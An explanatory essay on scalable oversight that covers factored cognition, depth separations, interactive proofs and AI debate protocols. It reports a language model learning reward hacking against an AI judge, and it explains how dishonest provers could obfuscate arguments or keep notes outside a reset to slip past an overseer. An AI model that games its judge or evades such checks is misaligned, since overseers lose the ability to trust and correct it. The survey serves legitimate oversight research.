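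Paul Christiano, one of Ought's board members, had described an idealized version in 2016. In it, a person can ask questions of a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same machine, so she can in effect consult copies of herself, who can consult further copies. Christiano named this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It works only if people pass on easier questions than the ones they received, because if someone forwards her question unchanged, each copy will do the same and none will answer it.

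Ought wanted AI systems to learn this way of reasoning because any bad result would then have to come from steps that people endorse. If each person asks two sub-questions, a tree with thirty levels has about a billion workspaces, so Ought planned to train a model to imitate a person with a few helpers instead of writing the trees out. Copies of that model would serve as the helpers in the next round, and each round would add a level to the tree that the model imitates. Ought noted that the trained model would reproduce the tree's answers but not its individual steps. An overseer would again have a network that outputs a verdict, though it would be trained to match a process she approves of.

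### The objection from intuition

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment with Rohin Shah (Part 2)*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described the factored cognition hypothesis as the claim that exponentially large trees of short human reasoning can solve arbitrarily complex tasks. He suggested a hard test in which a group of people who know no differential geometry would have to solve the last problem in a textbook on the subject. Each person would get only ten minutes, so that none of them could read the book.

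Shah has also raised the best-known objection to the hypothesis, which is that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan's way of solving problems seems to contain nothing that could be split up. Ramanujan could hear a very hard problem and answer it at once. In Shah's telling, he explained that he had asked himself what the answer should be, seen that it was a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one.

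One reply is that all thinking works this way. Most adults know that 5 × 8 is 40 but cannot observe how the answer comes to them, and nobody can watch themselves calculate where a ball will land. People talk about intuition only when they cannot explain a result afterwards. A mathematician who feels sure of a conjecture credits intuition until she finds a proof, and then she cites the proof, even though she was sure before she had it.

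Even if the reply is right and flashes of insight are not a separate kind of thinking, factored cognition still has a problem. Every decomposition ends in steps that a person does in one go, and experience determines which steps those are. A chess master sees at a glance that a position is lost where a beginner would need a long analysis. Nobody acquires that ability in 15 minutes, and a tree of beginners does not acquire it either, because what one of them learns reaches the others only as a written answer. Choosing sub-questions is hard for a similar reason, since the next useful question often depends on the results of several earlier ones, including those that led nowhere.

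These difficulties are mostly about finding an answer, and checking one requires less. A proof in linear algebra may contain the line

λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾,

which anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm without knowing what λ stands for or why somebody thought of it. An overseer who wants to rewrite a network's judgment also has an advantage over anyone trying to rewrite Ramanujan's. She can record every multiplication and addition in the network, so the computation already comes in small steps.

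### The argument from depth

Depth separations suggest another objection, which does not depend on psychology. It has four premises:

1. Some functions that small deep circuits compute need exponentially many gates in any shallow circuit.
2. The judgment that a deep network has learned is one of these functions.
3. Reasons that people can check one by one form a shallow circuit.
4. The reasons have to give the right verdict in every case.

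If all four are true, any set of checkable reasons for the judgment is exponentially long.

Mathematicians have proved premise 1, but with restrictions. For threshold gates, the proofs cover only the gap between depths 2 and 3, and only with limited weights. For ReLU networks beyond depth 3, they require exponentially steep slopes or exponentially distant inputs.

Premise 2 requires that a judgment people rely on be one of the hard functions, but no theorem shows this. A fifty-layer network may compute something that five layers could compute. The trained networks that Hanin and Rolnick examined had about as many linear regions as networks of the same size with one hidden layer. Urban and colleagues' best student kept nearly all of its teacher's accuracy with half the layers. Nobody has proved that learned judgments are easy to flatten either, and some probably are not. Brown-Cohen, Lindner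 and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, mention planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions under uncertainty. A computer can solve this problem in polynomial time, but under widely believed conjectures no circuit of logarithmic depth can solve it.

Premise 4 sometimes requires more than an overseer needs. An overseer deciding on one loan application doesn't need the reasons that apply to other applicants. But a rule that fits only that application is of little use to her. With parity, for example, each rule fits only one string, so to check the rule she has to work out the parity of that string.

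Premise 3 depends on the form in which somebody writes the reasons down.

### A list of separate reasons

A list is shallow by definition, so the lower bounds for depth 2 apply to it. Its minimum length depends on what is allowed as an item. Computing the parity of 100 bits takes 6.3 × 10²⁹ items if each is an AND of conditions, but only 100 items and a final score if each can be a count.

In circuit terms, anything an overseer can recognize at a glance is one of her gates. A chess master who can see that a position is lost has a gate that a beginner lacks, so she can give shorter reasons for a move. A radiologist who recognizes a suspicious shadow on sight needs fewer lines to justify a diagnosis than a student who has to measure its edges.

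Larger gates make the list shorter but harder to verify. The item "this scan looks like those of patients who later fell ill" could replace any list because it contains the whole judgment, but an overseer who accepts it has checked nothing. The theorems take the set of allowed gates as given, so they don't determine how large a step she should accept.

### A tree of sub-questions

A tree of sub-questions needs a separate copy of a result for each use, and the copies multiply from layer to layer.

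A circuit with 50 layers of two gates each has 100 gates. Suppose each gate uses the outputs of both gates in the layer below, and the gates in the bottom layer use two input bits. A tree for one of the two top gates needs both gates of layer 49, each of those needs its own copies of both gates of layer 48, and so on. The number of copies doubles at every layer, so the tree has 2⁵⁰ leaves, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵. An overseer reading one leaf a second would need about 36 million years to read them all.

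Copying the circuit naively produces a tree with 10¹⁵ leaves, but a tree with at most four leaves gives the same outputs. The circuit has two input bits, and each of the 16 functions of two bits has a formula with at most four leaves, the number that parity needs.

The collapse is less extreme if every layer also takes in one new input bit, so the output can depend on 50 bits. Copying still produces about 10¹⁵ leaves. Guessing the values in the middle, much as Valiant's method does, gives a smaller tree. The output is 1 exactly when the two gates of layer 25 have some pair of values that the lower half of the circuit produces and from which the upper half outputs 1. There are four pairs to try, and each leads to two questions about circuits half as deep, so each halving of the depth multiplies the number of questions by eight. Six halvings reduce 50 layers to single layers, where each question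 concerns one input bit, and the whole tree has at most 2 × 8⁶ = 524,288 leaves.

| Way of writing out the 50-layer circuit with 50 input bits | Size |
|---|---|
| Circuit, with shared results | 100 gates |
| Tree, by copying | about 10¹⁵ leaves |
| Tree, by guessing middle values | at most 524,288 leaves |

With this method, the tree grows only as the cube of the number of layers, because just two bits pass from one layer to the next. With w gates per layer, each halving requires trying 2ʷ combinations, and the number of leaves grows roughly as the number of layers to the power w + 1. The method therefore offers no worthwhile improvement for a network with thousands of units in each layer.

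Wide circuits might have compact trees of some other kind. Nobody has proved that even one function with polynomial-size circuits needs trees of more than polynomial size. Such a proof would also show that some polynomial-size circuits have no equivalent of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, and every polynomial-size tree can be rebalanced to logarithmic depth. The planning example relies on a conjecture of this kind. The proven gaps between tree and circuit size are polynomial. With AND, OR and NOT gates, a tree for parity on n bits needs at least n² leaves, while a circuit can compute it with about 3n gates. Fixing inputs at random, the method behind the switching lemma, can prove lower bounds of at most about n³ for trees.

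Stronger results exist for written proofs. A proof is tree-like if it uses each derived line only once, so a line that is needed again must be derived again. Refuting a logical formula means proving that no assignment of truth values satisfies it. De Rezende, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Superpolynomial Length Lower Bounds for Tree-Like Semantic Proof Systems*, constructed families of formulas in which almost every formula needs a superpolynomial number of lines to refute with a tree-like proof. This bound assumes a limit on line length, but the limit is nearly the length of the formula itself. The bound covers only tree-like proofs, so it does not establish that reusing lines would make the refutations short.

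Ought uses memoization to avoid repeating work. Before showing a workspace to someone, the system looks for an identical earlier one and, if it finds one, reuses what the earlier person did. The record is then no longer a tree, because its branches share answers. In the 50-layer example, the copied tree contains the same hundred or so questions many times over, so memoization cuts 10¹⁵ workspaces to about a hundred. It finds only exact matches, so if two people phrase the same sub-question differently, the work is still done twice.

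### A transcript with numbered steps

A transcript has one line per gate, so a circuit of s gates becomes s lines, whatever its depth. At each line, the overseer takes the earlier results as given and checks only the new step. The transcript has 100 lines for the 50-layer circuit and 20 for Telgarsky's interval folded twenty times.

This does not contradict the depth separation theorems, which are about circuits that must compute the output from the input alone. Someone checking a transcript also receives a claimed value for every gate. Checking is therefore shallow, because each line involves only a few numbers and no check has to wait for another, so a hundred people could check the hundred lines at the same time. If every line passes, the output is right. The transcript is like the one branch of Valiant's flattened circuit that has the correct guesses.

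So premise 3 fails for transcripts and for every judgment that a computer can reach in a reasonable time. In *A Perspective*, Poggio (2026) states the general result that any function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is a composition of polynomially many simple functions, each with a small, fixed number of inputs. The proof unfolds a program's run into a circuit. Poggio points out that because all AI models run on digital computers, the result covers every one of them, "even if that structure is not explicit in the trained architecture". He leaves open whether it covers everything that brains do.

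He also predicts that, if efficient computation always has this structure, engineers should be able to remove most of the weights in the fully connected layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, with little loss of accuracy. Each unit would then depend on only a few others. He cites evidence that some language models still work after up to 99 percent of their weights are removed. If the prediction holds in general, the lines of a transcript could be combined into somewhat larger steps that still involve few numbers.

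The theorem itself does not imply the prediction, because a function can have a simple decomposition that a network computing it does not follow. For example, a chain of two-bit steps can compute parity, but in the network that computes parity by counting, every unit uses all the bits.

### Correct steps and sound reasons

A transcript avoids exponential growth, but it can still be far too long to read. A language model with 27 billion parameters performs about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations for each token (a word or part of a word), because it uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. An overseer who checked one operation a second would take about 1,700 years to finish the transcript for a single token.

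Most of those lines do not depend on one another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the longest chain of dependent operations in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model of this size, has at most 11,662 steps. A million people could therefore check the lines in about 15 hours. Copying the computation into a tree is infeasible, because a tree of that depth could have up to 2¹¹⁶⁶² leaves, a number with 3,511 digits.

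The lines would also mean nothing to the people checking them. A typical one might multiply 0.318 by −0.052 and add the product to the result of line 40,112,907. In Ought's workspaces every question is in ordinary language, so the person who receives it can judge whether it makes sense. The numbers inside a network have no labels in ordinary language. Someone could try to combine thousands of small steps into a larger one with a name, such as "the applicant's income is stable", which would shorten the transcript and give it a meaning, but the name would have to describe accurately what the steps compute. Neither Poggio's theorem nor the depth separations show that a trained network contains groups of steps that can be named this way.

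Even when a transcript is short and readable, checking its lines verifies only that the network did what its weights prescribe, not that the weights are any good. If a loan model has learned to deduct points for certain postcodes, the line that deducts them is correct arithmetic, and so are all the others. The overseer hardly needs a transcript to check the arithmetic, because she can run the model again on another computer and compare the outputs.

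A correctly executed mathematical proof is also soundly reasoned, because each line must follow from earlier lines by a rule that mathematicians already accept and that never leads from true statements to a false one. Correct execution doesn't ensure sound reasoning in a neural network, because training picks the weights for their good results on past examples, and nobody has accepted them one by one as rules of inference. Factored cognition tries to restore the connection by having a person endorse each step. This helps only if the endorsed steps are the ones that produced the verdict.

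### Experiments with isolated steps

In some early experiments, the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, arithmetic expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, sorted by how deeply the operations were nested. GPT-3 either answered directly or first worked through the expression one operation at a time. In a second task, each function called the previous one twice. Separate queries to GPT-3 handled the calls, and further queries combined the results.

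| Depth | Nested, step by step | Nested, direct | Branching, factored | Branching, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Dividing the work improved accuracy at every depth. In the nested task, accuracy fell slightly when EleutherAI padded the direct answers with blanks to the length of the stepwise ones, so extra computing time does not explain the gain there.

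Accuracy still dropped quickly with depth, because one wrong step makes the answer wrong and the share of wrong steps rose, from 34 percent at depth 1 to 80 percent at depth 3 in the nested task. Every line had to repeat the whole remaining expression, so a longer expression made each step harder. On MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers, GPT-3 scored between 20.8 and 22.5 percent with or without worked solutions in its prompt, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the worked solutions did not show how to get from the text of a problem to the calculation.

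*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested whether isolated steps also make a model's written reasons a better guide to its answer. It compared three methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions, using a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. With chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning in one piece before answering. With factored decomposition, it writes sub-questions, answers each in a fresh context that does not include the original question, and then uses the answers to choose an option. For example, to decide whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch, it might answer separately how big a Great Dane is and how big a pouch is. An intermediate method uses the same sub-questions but keeps everything in one context. Later sub-questions can contain earlier answers,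 so factored decomposition produces a short transcript and not necessarily a tree.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changes when the reasoning contains inserted mistakes | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contains a bias | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

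The second row measures whether the answer depends on the written steps. With chain of thought, the model usually gave the same answer even after the researchers put errors into its reasoning, so an overseer who checked that reasoning would often have checked steps that did not affect the answer. The biases in the third row included hints from the user about which option to choose. Isolation protected the sub-answers from these hints because the model saw only the sub-question, such as one about the size of a Great Dane. In the last step, the model still saw the original question with its hint, and could disregard sub-answers that did not fit it.

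The improvement came with a drop of about four percentage points in accuracy. Even with factored decomposition, inserting mistakes into the steps left the final answer unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Some mistakes do not affect which option is right, so this is not always a fault, but it means the steps were far from the whole basis for the answer.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) took isolation much further. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Language models that had to write out the whole solution in one go had managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves. Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, to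 solve it with 20 disks in 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

Each call to the model made one move. The prompt contained a general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the winning answer is right with probability

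1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what they measured for answers of normal length, this gives:

| Lead required, k | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a thousand | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of k = 3. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total cost grows only slightly faster than the task. This depends on keeping the steps small. If each call had to make 1,000 moves and the error rate per move were 1 percent, a call would almost never get every move right, and a reliable solution would cost more than 10,000 times as much as one using a separate call for each move.

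Voting also depends on errors being independent. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer for a step, more votes won't correct it. In a preliminary test on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both runs. In the full run, some steps were harder than others, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format rather than repairing them, because these were more often wrong and tended to be wrong on the same steps. The error rate per step did not grow noticeably with the number of disks. It had grown with every level in EleutherAI's nested arithmetic, but there the model had to carry the whole expression along.

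The researchers supplied the strategy in the prompt, so the experiment tested only execution. That strategy works for even numbers of disks. With the standard strategy of this kind, a run on 21 disks would leave the tower on the wrong peg even if every vote were correct.

Finding the steps is a separate skill, and models that lack it gain little from dividing a task. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) tested three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 200 small programming tasks. In each task, the model saw examples of inputs and outputs and had to find a program that fit them. It could write the program directly, or set itself a subgoal, write a piece of code for it, and repeat this up to five times. Choosing subgoals raised Llama-3.1-8B from 5 solved tasks to 15. The best of the three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, solved 20 of the 200 with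 subgoals. A subgoal is useful only if the solver can reach it, so whoever divides the task needs to know what the solver can do. The paper's later experiments therefore started from models already trained in the programming language of the tasks.

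## Checking a long computation without reading all of it, 1990 to 2026

The transcript for a single token from a 27-billion-parameter language model has about 5 × 10¹⁰ lines. One wrong line can change the answer, but if only one is wrong, an overseer who checks a thousand lines at random has a one in 50 million chance of finding it. Around 1990, complexity theorists discovered that she can do far better by questioning whoever did the computation, even if she does not trust them.

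In an interactive proof, a prover that has done the computation answers questions from a verifier that has much less time and chooses some of the questions at random. An honest prover must always be able to convince the verifier, and a dishonest one must fail with high probability, whatever it answers.

### Adding up 2ⁿ numbers in n rounds

The basic tool is the sum-check protocol of Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. Suppose an overseer wants to know how many of the eight settings of the bits x, y and z make the formula "(x OR y) AND z" true. The polynomial

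g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z

is 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false, so the answer is the sum of its eight values. The prover claims that this sum is 3.

All arithmetic is modulo 13, which means that only the remainder after division by 13 counts. In the first round, the prover adds up g over y and z but leaves x open, which gives X + 1. The overseer checks that the values of X + 1 at 0 and 1 add up to 3. She then picks a random number from 0 to 12, say 5. The prover now has to show that g(5, y, z), summed over the four settings of y and z, is 5 + 1 = 6. The same thing happens with y and then with z:

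| Round | Prover sends | Overseer checks | She picks | Claim left to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X + 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 − 4Y | 5 + 1 = 6 | 4 | 5 − 16 = −11, or 2 |
| 3 | 2Z | 0 + 2 = 2 | 9 | 18, or 5 |

After the last round, the only remaining claim is that g(5, 4, 9) is 5. The overseer checks this herself by computing (5 + 4 − 20) × 9 = −99, which is 5 modulo 13.

If the prover had claimed a sum of 4, it would have had to send an expression whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2X + 1, instead of the true X + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false and true expressions agree on at most one of the 13 numbers the overseer might pick. At 5, the false expression gives 11 and the true one gives 6, so the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. Unless the overseer picks a number where the two expressions agree in some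 round, the last claim is also false, and the overseer's own calculation exposes it. The prover's chance of going undetected over three rounds is at most 3/13. With 100 variables and a prime near 2⁶¹ instead of 13, the chance is below one in ten quadrillion.

For 100 variables, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the overseer does 100 small checks and evaluates g once. This works because she asks about numbers other than 0 and 1. Changing even one of the original values changes the polynomial at most other points, so she can detect the error at almost any point she checks. Adi Shamir used this method to prove that interactive proofs can verify everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, even if they take exponential time.

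### Depth as the price of checking

Shamir's prover may have to do exponential work. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a 2008 paper, gives a protocol whose prover needs only polynomial time in the size of the circuit. The protocol checks the circuit one layer at a time, starting from the output.

Each gate in a layer has a binary number, and a polynomial in the digits of that number gives the gate's output. For example, if gates 00, 01, 10 and 11 output 1, 0, 1 and 1, the polynomial is 1 − b + ab, where a and b are the two digits. If the prover falsely claims that gate 11 outputs 0, the polynomial becomes 1 − b. Modulo 13, the two polynomials differ at 144 of the 169 possible points, although only one gate's output has changed.

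The value of a layer's polynomial at any point is a weighted sum over the gates in that layer, and each gate's output depends on two gates in the layer below. Sum-check therefore reduces a claim about one point in a layer to claims about two points in the layer below. A further exchange combines these two claims into one, and the protocol repeats the process from that layer. It ends at the input, whose polynomial the overseer can evaluate without help.

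For a circuit with n inputs, S gates and depth d, the overseer's running time is n times a polynomial in d and log S. She accepts a wrong output with probability at most one half, so twenty repetitions reduce that probability to below one in a million.

The overseer's work therefore depends much more on the number of layers than on the number of gates. She could even check an exponentially large flattened circuit easily if its wiring followed a simple pattern. The list of 2⁹⁹ rules for parity, for example, has only two layers, and the logarithm of its size is about 99, but the prover would have to evaluate every rule. Depth separations thus limit how far a prover can reduce the overseer's work by flattening the circuit first. The protocol saves her no work if the circuit is nearly as deep as it is large, like the chain of steps that folds an interval twenty times.

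This protocol suits large neural networks because they are shallow relative to their size. Gemma 3 27B performs about four million times as many operations for one token as there are steps in its longest chain of dependent operations. But the overseer also needs to know the weights. If they count as input, she has to read all 27 billion. If they are part of the circuit, its wiring has no short description, and the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues requires a preparatory computation as long as the circuit. She can do this before she sees the input. The protocol lets her verify that the network computed its verdict correctly, but it doesn't give her reasons for the verdict.

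### When a step is a human judgment

Interactive proofs of this kind need a precise definition of every step. No such definition exists for judging whether a contract clause is misleading, and the only way to find out may be to ask someone. Theorists model this person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions. Sum-check has trouble with oracles because it also needs values for inputs that contain numbers other than zero and one. The questions are encoded only in zeros and ones, and nobody can say how a person would answer one whose first bit is 5.

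The difficulty extends beyond sum-check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's theorem is false if a computation may consult an arbitrary oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* why no other method can succeed in general. Suppose a verdict depends on a million judgments that follow no pattern, and changing any one of them would reverse the verdict. A verifier with a single untrusted prover then has to check all million judgments.

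### Debate: one path through the tree

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding a second prover who argues against the first. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The full case for an answer may be a tree of arguments and counterarguments too large to write down, but each debate follows only one path through it.

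For example, suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16. There are actually six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. She splits her seven into four below 8 and three from 8 to 15, and Bob challenges the second count. Alice splits those three into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob again challenges the second count. She then claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the 14 and 15 count, so Alice has to say which of them is prime. She says 15, and the judge only has to check that 15 is 3 × 5. For 200-bit numbers, the debate takes about 200 rounds, while the fastest known method of counting takes about 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

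Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer through debates of polynomial length. The theorem assumes that both players have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. In the example, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. In practice, debate depends on the paper's central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which only experiments can confirm for a given kind of question.

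Debate suits the AND/OR circuits used in the early depth separations. The player who argues that the output is 1 chooses an input at every OR gate, and the player who argues that it is 0 chooses one at every AND gate, until the path reaches an input bit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge has to read. If each gate has two inputs, following a path takes at most one bit more than the circuit's depth. For a tree with 50 layers and 10¹⁵ leaves, the judge therefore reads at most 51 bits, although flattened versions of the tree may be extremely large.

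For deep circuits they used a different protocol, in which Alice writes down the output of every gate and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. This takes log₂ S + 3 bits for a circuit of S gates, or 43 bits for a trillion gates, and no longer depends on the circuit's depth. These results also assume all-powerful players and a judge who knows how the gates are connected.

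Irving and colleagues' only experiment used images of handwritten digits from MNIST. The judge was a small network that could classify a digit from six random bright pixels with 59.4 percent accuracy. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time. That rate fell to 74.4 percent if the liar didn't have to name a false digit in advance. Committing early matters in the theory too, because it prevents a liar from changing its claims to suit the path the debate takes.

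### Trees that nobody writes out

Ought's method also uses a tree without writing it out. Each round consists of amplification (giving a person copies of the model as helpers) and distillation (training a new model to imitate the result). Rohin Shah estimates that, with perfect distillation, 99 rounds could replace a tree of about 10³⁰ people, because a tree in which each person asks two others has 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 members after 99 levels. He expects imperfect distillation to multiply the number of rounds by perhaps a hundred, which he still considers reasonable.

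That factor depends on how errors accumulate. If an answer is wrong whenever one of its two sub-answers is wrong, the error rate roughly doubles with each round. A model that fails to match its teacher on one question in a million would give mostly wrong answers after about 20 rounds. People could slow this growth by asking the same question in several ways and comparing the answers, but only if the model doesn't make the same mistake each time.

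Distillation also has to flatten the tree. The model that imitates the tree must compute its answer in a fixed number of layers, however many levels the tree has, unless it writes out intermediate steps. The estimate therefore assumes that the tree's answers can be derived with much less computation, and that training finds a way to do it. This assumption fails for some trees, because a tree that large can work through every row of a truth table with 90 inputs, and a counting argument shows that most functions of 90 inputs have no small circuit of any depth.

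### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither knew where. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They give a method for it in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claim both "A" and "A implies F". Only the first claim is false if A is false, and only the second if A is true. To defend "A", choose another uncertain statement B and claim "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". Every further claim can be defended the same way. After 20 levels there are about a million claims, and exactly one of them is false. An opponent who cannot tell whether A, B and the others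 are true can do no better than guess which one it is.

Bob's strategy in the prime-counting debate fails here because he doesn't know which half contains the lie. He can say only that each claim has a small chance of being false and that they can't all be right. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument, a claim that holds up when she checks it, and two debaters who disagree about whether the rest contains errors.

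Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the players can do only polynomial-time computations, debate supports only conclusions in the class MA, which is much less than the original hope of PSPACE. A conclusion in MA has a polynomial-length proof that a polynomial-time checker can verify, possibly using random choices. Barnes and Christiano would still trust an argument if it is short enough to search completely, or if it stays valid unless many of its steps are wrong.

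### Writing everything out and checking one step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoided the problem by requiring the first player to write out the whole computation. The second player names a wrong step, and the judge checks it. If the computation takes T steps, each honest player needs time proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge asks a human does not depend on T. The judge must be able to question copies of the players separately, without any copy knowing what the others have said.

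Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this doubly-efficient debate because both the judge and the honest players are efficient. It rules out obfuscation because an honest opponent can find any mistake by redoing every step. It also works when the first player has to find a plan or proof, which the steps then verify. But it requires a full argument of polynomial length, made of steps that people can judge. The players must also predict human judgments accurately, since they cannot ask a person about each step.

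Human judgments vary, so the paper also covers answers with a random element. Irving and colleagues had pointed out that a dishonest player could choose convenient random outcomes that each look plausible but are very unlikely together. In the new protocol, both players contribute to each random number, so neither controls it. The first player must state the probability that people would say yes, for instance a 75 percent chance that raters find a serious flaw in a medical study. If the second player objects, the judge asks many raters.

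The number of raters depends on a constant K, defined so that if the probability of a yes changes by at most δ on every judgment, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The judge needs on the order of K² answers. With the constants in the published protocol, that means roughly 20 million answers to the same question when K = 1. If the computation is sensitive to every step, K can be as large as T, the number of steps, and the judge would do better to check them all.

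### Betting on where the error is

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues returned to debates that explore only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into q smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice has to pick one claim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She then breaks up that claim. A human judges the last claim, and Alice gains only if she was right about the direction of Bob's errors.

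Suppose Alice defends a false statement with four claims, one of which is false, and she doesn't know which. Bob gives each claim a 75 percent chance of being true, but gives zero chance that all four are true. Whichever claim Alice picks is true three times in four, so Bob's estimate is right on average and she gains nothing. She can't win because she doesn't know which claim is false, although not knowing protected her in the older protocol.

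The theorem requires that an honest Alice know the answer to every smaller question that comes up and that her argument be stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe, even if the errors occur together in the worst possible way. If both conditions hold on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels, then at equilibrium Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For ε = 1 percent, ρ = 4 and five levels, she would be right more than 95 percent of the time, provided the conditions fail on no more than about one question in 400,000.

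The paper's example of a stable argument is a majority vote among studies. If two-thirds of them find that a drug works, ρ is 4. But in a proof, every step has to be correct. If exactly one of q steps is wrong and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, each step fails with probability 1/q but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is q. Chains of strict reasoning, which suit a transcript best, are therefore the least stable arguments. The protocol rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

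Bob also needs considerable computing power. His work can grow like 2^(3q) · ρ^(2d), whereas the fully written argument has at most q^d final steps. By this formula, the players save work only when ρ² is less than q. For ρ = 4, q must be at least 17, and 2^(3q) is then more than two quadrillion. This factor counts as a constant because it doesn't grow with the length of the input, but it makes the method impractical for any overseer. The formula is an upper bound, so Bob may have strategies that need less computation.

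An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error and joined as authors. A July 2026 revision contains the new proof.

### One prover and many small judgments

Both kinds of debate need two capable players, at least one of whom is honest. The proof that a single prover is not enough relied on a verdict that changing any one human answer could reverse. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore considered robust computations, whose output stays the same even if a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong.

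To get a false verdict accepted, the prover must then misreport more than a fraction ε of the answers. The overseer can catch this by asking people a few of the questions herself. If 5 percent of the reported answers are false, a hundred random checks miss all of them only 0.6 percent of the time. She verifies the rest of the computation, which need not be robust, with algebraic methods related to sum-check. She needs on the order of 1/ε human answers, but in the versions that don't rely on cryptography, her other work still grows with the depth of the circuit.

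In October 2026, Guan, Kalai and colleagues removed this dependence on depth in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, using the fact that an overseer can save an AI model's state and return to it. The model, acting as the prover, first computes a long encoded record of its work. The overseer asks for one entry, restores the saved state, and asks for another. The model can't remember the earlier question, so it can't adapt its later answers to it. After one preparatory pass through the circuit, the overseer's work depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere the overseer doesn't reset.

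Guan and colleagues tested this with the MNIST judge from the first debate experiment as the oracle. The largest circuit called the judge 2²⁶ (about 67 million) times. The verifier needed about 76 calls, with a chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. The verifier took an eighth as long as running that circuit directly, not counting preparation, but it was slower than direct execution for circuits that made fewer than about seven million calls.

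The circuits in this test were designed to be robust. Chen and colleagues argue that a verdict should not depend on a few fallible judgments anyway, and suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects a verdict from isolated errors but does not help with a mistake that most people make.

### Debates between language models

Language models are now good enough to test debate as a training method. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment that used a language model's judgments of answers to mathematics problems as rewards. When researchers trained a single model this way, its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell because it learned to give answers the judge favored, even if they were wrong. Training with debate reduced this effect.

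Such gains can also come without following a path down a tree. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 test on code, logic and mathematics, one model proposed a solution and another criticized it. Further rounds in which the models answered each other brought no benefit over a single opening critique. The problems may have been easy enough for one comment to point out the mistake, so the test doesn't show whether longer arguments need more rounds.

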